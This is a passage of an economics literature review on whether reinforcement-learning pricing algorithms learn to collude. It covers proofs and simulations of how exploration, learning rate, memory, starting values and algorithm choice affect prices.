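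Now suppose a low price switches the colour and a high price leaves it unchanged. Extra output then makes a switch more likely from either colour. Let δ be 0.9 and let the chance of a switch be one half from either colour. If an extra 0.01 units of output raises the chance of a low price by three percentage points, m is 0.9 and b + m is 0.4, so competition is still stable. If it raises the chance by six points, m is 1.8 and b + m is 1.3, so competition is unstable.

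To see why, suppose a firm's rival produces slightly less in green and slightly more in red. Green is now the better state for the firm. It therefore has a reason to cut output in green, since a high price keeps the market there, and to raise output in red, since a low price takes the market back to green. Small differences between the colours grow because the firm's best reply exaggerates the rival's pattern, by a factor of 1.3 in the last example.

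Possnig proves that, for most price distributions in the class studied, a colour-switching memory can make competition unstable if the firms are patient enough. An equilibrium then exists with low output in green and punishingly high output in red. This equilibrium is stable if two ratios, one per colour, are both at least zero and add to at most 1. Each ratio compares how fast output changes the chance of switching colour with how fast it changes the margin between price and marginal cost. In the same market, if firms remember only whether the last price was high or low, competition is the only symmetric equilibrium.

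Both memories hold a single bit computed from the same prices, so a list of the data an agent receives isn't enough to tell them apart. The code would be enough, but b, k and the effect of output on prices are facts about the market rather than the code. *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026) extends the approach to repeated price competition and also finds that monitoring and market conditions together determine whether competitive or collusive outcomes emerge.

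### Lock-in after exploration ends

Possnig's agents keep exploring, and their value estimates become accurate. Agents that stop exploring early can keep prices high because their estimates are wrong. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, study Q-learners that have separate tables, see all of last round's prices and stop exploring at a deadline, after which each seller always charges the price it rates highest.

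They prove that the sellers will charge a given high price forever if two conditions hold at the deadline. First, each seller must rate that price above all others, both after the prices of the last exploration round and after a round in which everyone charged the high price. Second, after a round in which everyone charged the high price, no seller may rate any other price above the value of charging the high price forever. This value is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in the example game with δ = 0.9. The second condition is needed because each seller's estimate for the high price will move towards 30. If a seller rated the high price at 35 and the low price at 32, its estimate for the high price would fall below 32, and it would then undercut.

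These conditions can hold even when undercutting is profitable. Suppose A and B start with every estimate at zero, a learning rate of 0.1 and ten rounds of softmax (also called Boltzmann) exploration. The chance that a seller prices high is 1/(1 + e^(−gap/0.1)), where the gap is its estimate for high minus its estimate for low. The 0.1 in this formula is the temperature, and a higher temperature makes choices more random. Before the first round, A priced high and B priced low.

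- In round 1, both estimates are zero, so each seller in effect tosses a coin. Both price high with probability 25%. Each earns 3, but records it under "A high, B low".
- In round 2, the sellers are in the state "both high" for the first time, where the estimates are still zero. Both price high again with probability 25%, and each raises its estimate for doing so to 0.3.
- In round 3, both price high with probability 91%, and the estimate rises to 0.6.
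- In round 4, the probability is 99%, and in later rounds it is higher still.

The probability that both sellers price high in all ten rounds is 5.6%. If they do, by the deadline each values the high price at about 2.6 and the low price at zero. The estimate for the high price then climbs towards 30, while the estimate for the low price stays at zero because neither seller ever tries it. Undercutting would have earned 4. This is spurious collusion, and a test for punishment would not detect it.

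Chica and colleagues use the probability of this path as a lower bound on the probability of lock-in, since other paths also lead there. The bound is loose. The first two rounds are always random, so it cannot exceed 1/16 with two sellers and two prices, or about 1 in 50,000 with two sellers and fifteen prices. It is higher when the agents explore less, when they learn faster and when collusive profits are larger.

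Sellers can lock into the competitive price in the same way. If the coin tosses come up low in the first two rounds, the sellers earn 1 each time and start to favour the low price. In the example, they price low in all ten rounds with probability 2.2%. The same code and starting values can therefore lead to permanently high or permanently low prices. The bound is larger for the high price because a profit of 3 reinforces a choice faster than a profit of 1, but comparing two lower bounds doesn't establish which outcome is more likely.

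The sellers' initial estimates can also determine the outcome. Chica and colleagues show that if these estimates are random, the high price can start with a lead too large for exploration to overturn. This requires the sellers to learn little while exploring, with learning rates that add up to less than a quarter over the exploration phase. At a rate of 0.001, that phase must last fewer than 250 rounds.

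With long exploration, sellers try undercutting many times. The conditions for lock-in are the same, but an undercut now has a low estimate only if the rival's responses have made it yield low profits. The tables may then contain a grim trigger, or a rule under which sellers drop to the competitive price and then raise it back in steps. As long as nobody deviates, the observed prices are the same as in the case without punishment.

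### Two sellers sharing one table

Bertrand and colleagues study self-play, where two Q-learning sellers share a single table. They prove that sellers who start by always pricing low learn win-stay, lose-shift without any exploration, provided the right entries in the table start with optimistic values.

Here, the example game has δ = 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.1, and both sellers have just priced low. The table below tracks the four estimates that matter.

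| Last round | Price now | Start | After 13 rounds | After 21 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | high | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Both low | low | 5.00 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Both high | high | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Both high | low | 7.00 | 7.00 | 5.91 |

At first, the sellers price low every round and earn 1, so their estimate for the low price falls towards 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. After 13 rounds it is below 4, and they both try the high price. But after a round of joint high pricing they still rate low above high, so they alternate between the two. Each return to low earns them only 1, which reduces their estimate for pricing low after joint high pricing. After 21 rounds that estimate is below 6, and from then on both price high in every round. If their prices ever differed, they would both price low in the next round, because they still rate low above high in that situation.

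Small changes to the starting values change the result. If the first entry in the table were 2, the estimate for low could never fall below 2, and the sellers would price low forever. If the third entry were 4.2, they would alternate forever, because the estimate for low after joint high pricing never falls below about 4.4. Someone with the code and these numbers could work out the exact outcome without running the code.

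With random exploration, this outcome is no longer certain. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, for small enough exploration and learning rates, the sellers leave "always low" with high probability and reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating pattern. In their simulations, which used payoffs more favourable to cooperation, no pair cooperated at an exploration rate of 20%, because win-stay, lose-shift is no longer an equilibrium at that rate.

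An agent can acquire optimistic starting values from earlier training, without anyone setting them deliberately. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the agent on random play, where low prices earn well because the other seller prices high half the time. Neural-network agents that played 500 rounds against a random opponent and then trained against themselves also learned win-stay, lose-shift. Such earlier training may not be visible in the agent's code.

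The proof depends on the sellers sharing a table. Sellers that share a table and don't explore always make the same choice, so neither learns what it would earn by undercutting alone. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the major limitation of their analysis, though they cite simulations in which sellers with separate tables still used win-stay, lose-shift most of the time.

### Agents that never stop exploring

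Sellers with separate tables and constant exploration keep moving from one rule to another. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) therefore predicts how much time Q-learners with one round of memory spend in each rule. It compares the gap between the estimates for the two prices at each equilibrium. Each update shifts an estimate only a little, so a small gap is easier to reverse than a large one.

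In the example game with δ = 0.9 and almost no exploration, two sellers using win-stay, lose-shift value the high price at 30 after a round in which both priced high. Undercutting once would be worth 4 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.2, so the gap is 0.8. Two sellers who always price low value the low price at 10 and a single high price at 9, so the gap is 1. This slightly larger gap suggests that low prices will narrowly dominate. If each seller earned 3.5 instead of 3 when both priced high, the gap under win-stay, lose-shift would be 1.75, and the forecast would reverse.

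The boundary that Meylahn and Schäfer derive from this idea is a heuristic, not a theorem. They used it to classify simulated parameter settings by whether cooperation would dominate, with macro F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95 (1 means no errors). They expect it to apply only where the shares of time have settled, which can take very long when learning and exploration are slow.

The exploration rule can determine which equilibrium the firms reach. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, each firm holds a belief about its rivals' policies, responds to it almost optimally, and periodically tests it against what the rivals did. It replaces a belief that fails and sometimes replaces one that passes, though less often the more it expects to earn. For example, if the probability of replacing a belief that passes is 0.01 raised to the power of the firm's profit per round,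 a firm earning 1 replaces such a belief one time in a hundred, and a firm earning 3 does so one time in a million.

The firm with the lowest profit is the most likely to upset the current outcome, so in the long run the process favours equilibria in which the worst-off firm earns the most. Longer memory can raise that minimum but never lower it. This is why collusion can be the lasting outcome here, whereas Xu and Zhao found that only competition lasts among memoryless agents whose exploration rate doesn't depend on their earnings. A designer could steer the outcome in one firm's favour by making it explore more readily than the others at the same profit.

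### What the design leaves open

Observing rivals lets agents punish them, but it isn't necessary for high prices, since agents without memory can coordinate through spontaneous coupling. Nor does it guarantee high prices. Possnig's firms and the sellers that Chica and colleagues study can learn to compete even when they see past prices.

Patience is no better as a predictor. With δ = 0.1, no punishment could deter undercutting in the example game. But there is still about a 5.6% chance that nobody undercuts during the ten exploration rounds, in which case prices stay high permanently. A regulator who cleared an algorithm because its discount factor was below the grim-trigger threshold would have ruled out genuine collusion on the high price, but not spurious collusion.

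When a design involves chance, a forecast can usually give at most a probability. *Can Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?* (2024) notes that the algorithms previously shown to collude lacked convergence guarantees. It summarises tools for calculating how likely collusion is in two simple pricing environments, for one algorithm that has such a guarantee.

Someone who can read the tables during training can sometimes predict lock-in with certainty instead of only giving its probability. Chica and colleagues show that lock-in is certain, even before exploration ends, once two conditions hold. The first is that, in every state, the estimate for the high price exceeds the estimate for each alternative by more than twice the amount that the remaining updates could move any estimate. The second is that the estimates for the alternatives are far enough below the value of charging the high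 price forever.

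## Simulations that change exploration, learning rate and what agents observe

The proofs cover limiting cases, such as agents that almost never explore, while simulations show what happens at ordinary settings. Most of these simulations use tabular Q-learning. Because researchers can change one setting while holding the rest fixed, simulations are the most direct test of whether someone could predict an outcome from the settings in the code.

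### The 2020 baseline

Later studies in this area follow the design that Calvano and colleagues used in 2020. Two sellers in the standard differentiated market chose among fifteen prices, remembered both prices from the previous period and had a discount factor of 0.95. The researchers combined 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 exploration schedules, and ran each of the 10,000 combinations 1,000 times. Each seller's table had 3,375 entries. Random exploration alone would update an entry about 4 times under the fastest-fading schedule and about 450 times under the slowest. A run ended once neither seller had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods.

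The average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across the grid. It tended to be highest when the sellers explored a lot and had a low learning rate, although taking either to an extreme reduced it. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, translated the original Fortran program into Python and found the same range of profit gains and the same price wars after a forced price cut. This makes a programming error an unlikely explanation for the results. But the replication uses the same market and algorithm, so it gives no reason to expect similar results in other markets or with other algorithms.

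When both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78 and the researchers forced one to undercut, the other lowered its price by about 13% in the next period, however large the original cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods, and the seller that undercut lost 3 to 4% of its discounted profits. Rivals responded more harshly at settings with higher profit gains (correlation 0.76).

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) shows that a forced price cut can still be misleading, because sellers may appear to punish undercutting when only one of them would be punished for it. Suppose sellers A and B both price low after a round in which A alone priced low, and price high otherwise. If researchers force A to undercut, both sellers price low in the next round and then return to the high price, so A loses money overall unless it is very impatient. But B could undercut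 A in every round without any response. In the 2020 runs at the main setting, both sellers were responding optimally to each other in about half of cases, and the average loss from not doing so was only about 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later calculated a loss of 17.5% for their own pairs, so it remains unclear how well such sellers optimise.

Calvano and his co-authors also changed other features one at a time, starting from a profit gain of 0.85. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the profit gain to 0.16, barely above the 0.12 that rounding alone can produce. The profit gain rose slightly when the discount factor was lowered further, and fell when the discount factor came very close to 1. The researchers attribute this pattern to the discount factor affecting both how fast a Q-learner replaces old information and how much it values the future.

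With three sellers the profit gain was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56. Some of this decline may reflect insufficient training, because each extra seller makes the table much larger. With more exploration and a lower learning rate, the profit gain for three sellers rose to about 0.75. Random changes in demand also reduced the profit gain, to between 0.70 and 0.80 depending on their size. The largest obstacle was a firm that entered and left the market at random, which reduced the profit gain to below 0.60 and made undercutting profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

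### Exploration and the learning rate

Too little exploration can produce high prices. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Abada and Lambin simulated agents that buy and sell a storable good, as battery operators do. The agents quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin attribute this to imperfect exploration, which would make the collusion spurious. In *Collusion by mistake* (2024), Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found that such Q-learners became more competitive when they explored more thoroughly.

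The 2020 simulations seem to conflict with this, since more exploration there tended to go with higher profits and with more pairs responding optimally to each other. Den Boer and colleagues help explain why by analysing a two-price version of the same market. Punishment works only if a rival's next price depends on what a seller did, which isn't the case while the rival chooses mostly at random. They calculate that grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only once exploration has fallen below about 52%, and win-stay, lose-shift only below about 29%. With an exploration rate of e^(−0.0001t), exploration falls to these levels after 6,633 and 12,308 periods. In 1,000 simulated runs, pairs of sellers started to adopt each rule at about the predicted time.

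The sellers also need enough exploration after that point to find these rules. At this setting, 46% of pairs ended with one of the two rules. That share fell to 1% when exploration faded 100 times faster and rose to 55% when it faded 100 times more slowly. In the main set of runs at the 0.0001 setting, more than half of the pairs ended without either rule, yet both sellers charged the high price in about 75% of periods, so much of the high pricing had a cause other than punishment.

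Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that the effect of exploration depends on the game. They ran 900,000 simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, varying the exploration schedule, learning rate, memory, discount factor and payoffs. Each agent earned 25 if both defected and 32, 40 or 48 if both cooperated. If only one defected, it earned 50 and the other earned 12.

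Take agents with a one-round memory, a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95. When the researchers raised the expected number of random updates per table entry from 20 to 1,000, cooperation changed as follows:

| Reward for mutual cooperation | Change in cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| 32 | about 30 percentage points lower |
| 40 | about 29 percentage points higher |
| 48 | about 31 percentage points higher |

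A plausible explanation is that more exploration gives agents more accurate estimates. Accurate estimates favour defection if cooperation yields little more than mutual defection, and a rule that can sustain cooperation if it yields much more. The strategies the agents learned fit this explanation. In the games most favourable to cooperation, extra exploration made win-stay, lose-shift more common. It also eventually reduced a less robust pattern in which agents cooperate only after both have defected, and so alternate between cooperation and defection. Someone who knows the exploration schedule but not the payoffs therefore can't tell whether more exploration would help or hinder coordination.

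The learning rate has no consistent effect either. In regressions by Kasberger and colleagues, raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.25 increased average cooperation by about 2 percentage points among agents with a one-round memory, but decreased it by about 2 points when the data also included agents with longer memories. The effect was larger in some games. With a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation fell from about 40% to about 20% as the learning rate rose from 0.15 to 0.25.

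By comparison, raising the reward from 32 to 48 added about 31 points on average, and raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.95 added about 43. The reward is a property of the game, so it does not appear in the agents' learning settings.

### Counterfactual updating and starting values

Counterfactual updating makes an agent less dependent on exploration. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) compared sellers with and without it in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, the working-paper version of their 2024 article. The sellers offered identical goods and gave no weight to future profits. Each unit cost 2, and the monopoly price was 10. Sellers with counterfactual updating quickly converged to a price just above cost, while those that learned only from the price they had charged settled far above cost.

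Random exploration was a poor substitute because it lowered prices only to a limited extent. The researchers let sellers of the second type explore for twice as long as they had originally taken to settle, then stopped the exploration and let prices settle again.

Using the simple economic fact that demand does not rise when the price rises worked much better. Suppose a seller charges 7 and sells one unit, for a profit of 5. At a price of 6 it would also have sold at least one unit, earning at least 4. If its profit estimate for 6 is below 4, it can raise the estimate without knowing the rival's price or the exact demand. Likewise, a seller that sells nothing at 7 can conclude that it would have sold nothing at 8. Having more competitors also helped. With five sellers, prices showed little tendency to settle above the competitive level, even without counterfactual updating.

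In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues attribute the high prices to the sellers' inflated starting values, which replaced random exploration. After showing this for sellers without memory, they repeated the comparison with sellers that remembered the previous period's prices. With inflated starting values, prices were high even when the discount factor was close to zero, and the sellers didn't retaliate against a forced price cut. With neutral starting values and random exploration, impatient sellers priced competitively, while sufficiently patient ones earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and punished undercutting.

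Both groups found that random exploration lowers prices among sellers that cannot profitably collude, but they differ on how much. Asker and his co-authors added exploration to inflated starting values, whereas the reply replaced one with the other. When Calvano and his co-authors combined the two, more random exploration brought prices closer to cost.

Asker and colleagues found that patient sellers that remembered past prices still charged more than the competitive price when they used counterfactual updating, though significantly less than sellers that learned only from their own choices. A comparison with sellers that could not respond to past prices showed that much of the excess was unrelated to punishment.

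Calvano and colleagues point out that these results also depend on the assumptions about demand and rivals that the designer builds into the program, which it needs to calculate counterfactuals. The sellers in these simulations assumed competitive behaviour from their rivals, which makes collusion harder to learn. Two programs that both use counterfactual updating could therefore behave differently because their models of the market differ.

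### Memory and observation

The effect of removing memory on prices depends on the other settings. In the 2020 simulations, memoryless sellers had a profit gain only slightly above what rounding would produce. Those sellers had neutral starting values and explored for a long time, unlike the memoryless sellers that kept prices high in the 2023 reply. In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, which Calvano and colleagues discuss, Q-learners chose quantities instead of prices, and the short-sighted ones without memory restricted output even more than the others. The 2023 reply suggests that exploration faded too fast in that study for the agents to learn properly.

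Agents can also coordinate when they see their rivals' behaviour only indirectly. The battery operators studied by Abada and Lambin observed past market prices and their own payoffs, and still reached outcomes that looked collusive. In a 2021 study by Calvano and his co-authors, Q-learners that chose quantities under uncertain demand also colluded despite imperfect monitoring.

A longer memory has little effect on cooperation on average. In the simulations by Kasberger and colleagues, agents that remembered two rounds cooperated about 1 percentage point more than agents that remembered one, and remembering a third round made even less difference. Longer memory raised or lowered cooperation depending on the game and the other settings.

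Agents with unequal memories have received less attention. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* (2026), Siegieda simulated two Q-learning sellers of identical goods that took turns setting one of seven prices between 0 and 1. Production cost nothing, and the monopoly price was 1/2. In the baseline, each seller remembered its rival's last price. In a second version, one seller remembered nothing, and in a third, one seller remembered both its rival's last price and its own. Siegieda ran each version 1,000 times, changing only the random seed, and grouped the runs by their final prices.

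| Final price | Both remember one price | One remembers nothing | One remembers two prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | none | 74% | none |
| 1/3 | 42% | 16% | 41% |
| 1/2 (monopoly) | 25% | 8% | 51% |
| 2/3 | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Repeating cycle | 30% | none | 5% |

Giving one seller a longer memory doubled the share of runs that ended at the monopoly price. Removing one seller's memory eliminated the cycles, but most of those runs ended at a price that earned little more than the competitive profit. Siegieda writes that prices in that version were higher than in the baseline, but the paper's figures imply they were lower, averaging about 0.23 compared with 0.42. Unequal memory made prices more stable in both versions, but raised them only when one seller's memory was lengthened.

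### Runs that differ only in their seeds

The average profit gain in the baseline column is 0.75, measured against the most competitive equilibrium of the turn-taking game, but the gain varies between runs. It is 1 in runs at the monopoly price, about 0.77 in runs at a price of 1/3, and about 0.52 in runs with price cycles. In a cycle, the sellers undercut each other for a while, and then one of them raises its price sharply before they reach the competitive level. The price stays constant in the other runs, although the sellers' code and settings are identical.

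By about the middle of each run, exploration had nearly stopped and the pattern no longer changed. Random events during early exploration had therefore determined which pattern emerged. Siegieda doesn't identify which events mattered, so the settings can be used to forecast how often each pattern occurs but not what a particular pair will do.

Profits varied less in the market that Calvano and colleagues studied. At their main setting, the average profit gain was 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The two sellers settled on the same constant price as each other in 28% of runs and on different constant prices in 37%, while prices cycled in the rest. The training setup was therefore a good guide to the sellers' profits in that market but a poor guide to their prices.

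### Whether the learning is too slow to matter

At the midpoint of the 2020 grid, Q-learners took 850,000 periods on average to settle on these outcomes. That is about 97 years if sellers update prices every hour, or 1.6 years if every minute.

Den Boer and colleagues argue that a firm would not care about profits so far in the future. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after period 165 add at most 0.1% to the total value. In those first 165 periods the sellers are still choosing prices almost entirely at random. Random pricing gives a profit gain of about 0.5 in this market, but only because most of the fifteen available prices are above the competitive level. If the list were centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn about 0.17 per period, less than the competitive profit of 0.22.

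A discount factor of 0.999975 would extend the relevant horizon to about 400,000 periods, but making the sellers more patient is not a straightforward solution to the problem. In the two-price game, the share of pairs that learned to punish undercutting fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1, even when the researchers slowed the decline in exploration.

Calvano and colleagues note that profits begin to rise well before the sellers settle, and that firms could train their programs in advance. To test the value of such training, they paired trained sellers with new partners and switched off exploration. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Den Boer and colleagues answer that even this recovery takes far more than 165 periods, and that a firm can't learn its customers' demand in a simulation.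 Faster algorithms may be a better answer to the problem of slow learning. The 2023 reply cites work by Frick in which actor-critic learners learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learners.

The figure of 165 periods also assumes that the firm has the same discount factor as its pricing program. A firm that discounts profits by 10% a year values a dollar earned 1.6 years from now at about 86 cents, whatever discount factor the program uses. For a firm that updates prices every minute, the cost of learning is a greater problem, because at the main setting in the 2020 study its program would still be choosing two thirds of its prices at random after more than two months.

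The *Management Science* version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the sellers must use the same algorithm, settings and price list, and start at the same moment. It argues that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement. It also reports that a firm facing a Q-learner could earn more by switching to another standard algorithm.

Q-learners can coordinate without matching in every respect. In the 2020 simulations, the profit gain was still 0.76 when one seller's costs were half the other's, and it stayed above 0.70 under several sets of starting values. In Siegieda's simulations, sellers with unequal memories coordinated too. However, these results don't show that a firm would choose Q-learning.

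### Which effects are consistent

The table lists each setting's effect on prices or cooperation among Q-learners. Only some effects have the same sign across studies.

| Change | Usual effect | Is the sign stable? |
|---|---|---|
| More exploration | Fewer high prices caused by poor learning, but more learned punishment where cooperation pays well | No, it depends on the payoffs and starting values |
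| Higher learning rate | Small on average | No |
| Inflated starting values in place of random exploration | Higher prices | Yes, in the pricing simulations |
| Counterfactual updating | Lower prices | Yes in pricing, but not in some auctions |
| Higher discount factor | Higher prices and more cooperation | Mostly, but it can reverse near 0 and near 1 |
| No memory for either seller | Near-competitive prices after long exploration from neutral starting values | No, prices can stay high with other settings |
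| Longer memory | Small on average | No |
| Less information about rivals | Coordination often survives | Unclear, with few direct comparisons |
| More sellers | Lower prices | Yes |
| More prices to choose from, with the same exploration | Lower prices | Yes |

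## Simulations that change the algorithm or pair unlike agents

Few of a Q-learner's settings affect prices consistently across studies. The choice of algorithm might predict prices better, since algorithms differ in more basic ways, such as whether they choose at random and whether they use the rival's price.

### Seven learners in one market

Bichler and colleagues paired seven learning algorithms, none of them a language model, in every combination, including each with a copy of itself. They ran the resulting 28 markets for ten million periods with ten seeds each. The two sellers offered identical goods at a unit cost of 0.10 and chose among 21 prices up to 0.36. The seller with the lower price got all the customers, and the two split them if their prices were equal. Buyers would pay at most 0.36, so this was also the monopoly price. Because prices rose in steps of 0.013, the one-shot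 game had three equilibrium prices, 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126, and the researchers counted all three as competitive.

| Learner | How it chooses a price | What it learns from | Rivals with which prices stayed above the competitive range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | Draws prices at random, giving more weight to those that have earned more | Own profit | None |
| BM-RM (Blum–Mansour regret matching) | Combines several simpler learners so that its swap regret vanishes | Own profit | None |
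| UCB | Takes the price with the highest average profit plus a bonus for rarely tried prices | Own profit | UCB, PPO |
| PPO (proximal policy optimisation) | Shifts its choice probabilities in small steps towards prices that led to higher profits than expected | Sampled stretches of play | UCB, weighted fictitious play |
| FTRL (follow the regularised leader) | Favours the prices that would have earned most so far, with a penalty that discourages extreme choices | Rival's price | None |
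| Full-information regret matching | Moves towards prices that it would have done better to charge | Rival's price | None |
| Weighted fictitious play | Makes the best reply to a forecast of the rival's price, based mostly on recent prices | Rival's price | PPO |

Of the 21 markets without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices, compared with 5 of the 7 markets with UCB. On an index where 0 means pricing at cost and 1 means the highest price, the three exceptions were two UCB sellers at 0.93, UCB against PPO at 0.25, and PPO against weighted fictitious play at 0.46. The result for two UCB sellers fits the proofs that identical UCB sellers experiment at the same time.

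Someone who predicted competition in every market, without reading any code, would have been right in 25 of 28 cases. Learning that one seller used UCB, or that one used PPO, would have lowered the chance of competition only to 5 in 7.

PPO and weighted fictitious play each priced competitively against a copy of itself, but together they kept the price almost halfway to the ceiling. A regulator that tested learners only in self-play would have flagged UCB and cleared both of them. Weighted fictitious play follows its rival's recent prices predictably, so PPO, which aims at total profit over time, may have learned to raise its own price to get its rival to follow. Bichler and colleagues did not test this explanation.

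In all three exceptions, the sellers were missing profitable price cuts. The researchers calculated how much each seller could have gained per period by switching to the best single price against the prices its rival had been charging. The two sellers' gains added up to 217 for the two UCB sellers, 87 for PPO and weighted fictitious play, and 47 for UCB and PPO, in a market where the monopoly profit was 260. In the other markets, the total was at most 7.1. This calculation assumes that the rival would not respond to a price cut, so it can't establish whether a threat of punishment kept prices high. The two UCB sellers didn't use each other's prices, so their collusion was spurious.

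The type of feedback learners used predicted how soon prices fell better than it predicted where they ended up. When both learners used the rival's price as feedback, the market settled at competitive prices within 10,000 periods. The median time was 50,000 periods when only one did and 600,000 when neither did. If sellers update prices every hour, these times are about 14 months, 6 years and 68 years.

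The experiment cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of its settings, because each learner had only one configuration. It also left out Q-learning, the algorithm behind most reports of high prices.

### Deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces tables with neural networks, which let an agent apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the same long-run values as Q-learning but learns from random samples of its past experience. PPO also usually uses a neural network. If simple Q-learners can keep prices high, one might expect more capable algorithms to do so more easily.

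Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite. They ran each algorithm against a copy of itself in three markets, with 15 prices and 20 seeds. The Q-learners trained for a million periods and the deep learners for 100,000. The table gives the approximate profit gains.

| Market | Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
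|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiated goods | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Identical goods | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Identical goods, limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

Q-learning had the highest profit gain in every market, but the order of the other two algorithms depended on the market. Deng and colleagues suggest that Q-learners settle on high prices because they update after every period, on recent experiences that are all alike. DQN's random sampling breaks up such runs of similar experiences. They did not run a separate experiment to test this explanation.

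Whether a setting matters can also depend on the algorithm. When the sellers could see only their own past prices, DQN and PPO behaved much as before. Q-learners that remembered one or two of their own prices moved close to the competitive level, whereas those that also saw the rival's prices stayed above it. When Q-learners saw both sellers' prices, their own prices fell as memory grew from one round to three, but this may be due to the size of the table they had to learn rather than to memory itself. With 15 possible prices and three rounds of both sellers' prices, a Q-learner's table has about 171 million entries, and a run of a million periods can update at most a million of them.

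By contrast, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024) found in *By Fair Means or Foul* that groups of three or five deep learners, using PPO or DQN, ended above the competitive benchmark in every setting, with profit gains above 0.7. PPO sellers earned more than DQN sellers, and hiding rivals' prices made little difference. Conjeaud also cites a 2021 study by Hettich in which deep Q-learners reached high prices faster than ordinary Q-learners.

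Part of the disagreement comes from the benchmark. Schlechtinger and colleagues used a competitive price of 1.01, just above the unit cost of 1, in all three of their demand settings. In two of these settings, some buyers choose a more expensive seller. A seller that earns only 0.01 per unit could then profit by raising its price even if its rivals did not, so 1.01 is not an equilibrium and higher prices are not necessarily collusive.

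The benchmark is sound in the third setting, where buyers always choose the cheapest seller, and the study reports high prices there too. In the other two studies, PPO priced competitively against itself in comparable markets, but with two sellers choosing from a list of prices. The sellers in this study chose how much to change their last price and restarted from random prices every 365 periods. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which of them matters. Knowing that a seller was trained with PPO is therefore not enough to predict competitive prices.

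Deng and colleagues also paired unlike algorithms. They trained two Q-learners together, then froze one and let a new DQN or PPO seller learn against it. The frozen seller charged about 1.8 against DQN and 1.75 against PPO, while the new seller settled near 1.6 and took most of the profit. That is still well above the competitive price of 1.47, though the researchers describe the result as a win for competitive pricing. At prices of 1.6 and 1.8, the standard demand formula gives the two sellers an average profit gain of about 0.6, the same as for two Q-learners, so the new algorithm changed how the profit was split more than it changed the total. A real rival might also react to the new seller, which the frozen one could not do.

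To pair DQN with PPO, the researchers trained each algorithm in its own copy of the market against a version of the other, which they replaced every 1,000 periods. They conclude that mixing algorithms makes high prices less likely. But in PPO's copy of the market, PPO stayed near the competitive price while DQN's price rose towards the monopoly level, so the experiment is weak evidence that mixing algorithms protects buyers.

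### Designers who choose their settings strategically

When Deng and colleagues gave two Q-learners different learning rates, the faster learner tended to charge less and earn more. A firm therefore has a reason to consider its rival's settings when choosing its own. Two studies model this choice as a game between the algorithms' designers and reach conclusions that seem to conflict.

In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) lets each of two firms choose a constant exploration rate, which may be zero, for a Q-learner without memory. The Q-learners then play each other forever, and each firm cares only about its long-run average payoff. Conjeaud proves that both firms earn more than the competitive payoff in every equilibrium where they don't randomise their choice of exploration rate. The proof covers symmetric games whose actions can be ranked from least to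 most cooperative, provided that both players choosing the least cooperative action is an equilibrium and that each player benefits when the other cooperates more. The prisoner's dilemma meets these conditions, as does the differentiated pricing market if the available prices run from the competitive to the monopoly level.

The example prisoner's dilemma shows why. Suppose A never explores and B explores 10% of the time.

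- At some point B prices low for so long that A's estimate for the high price falls below the value of always pricing low. A then prices low forever, because it never experiments.
- B learns to price low too, but half of its random draws still land on the high price. It prices high in 5% of rounds and earns 0 in them, so its average is 0.95. A earns 4 in those rounds and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.15.
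- If neither firm explores, each earns at least 1 on average. From some starting estimates they price high forever and earn 3. The starting estimates are random, so the expected payoff is above 1.

A firm can therefore earn more than 1 by setting its exploration rate to zero, whatever its rival does. No outcome in which a firm earns 1 or less can be an equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't specify how much more than 1 the firms will earn. In simulations of the differentiated market, Conjeaud found one equilibrium without exploration and another in which both firms explored more than was best for their joint profit. Simulations of the prisoner's dilemma suggest why firms explore too much. The program that explores more learns sooner that defecting earns more, and exploits the other until the other learns this too. But the extra exploration shortens the periods of mutual cooperation. With more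 players, each one bears less of that loss, and equilibrium payoffs fall closer to the competitive level.

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, let each of two firms choose a learning rate, a constant exploration rate and a discount factor for its pricing program, with ten options for each setting. They simulated all one million pairs of settings, 40 times each. The firms sold identical goods, had no costs, chose among seven prices and saw the rival's last price. Each firm's payoff was its average profit over all 40,000 rounds, including the rounds when its program was still learning.

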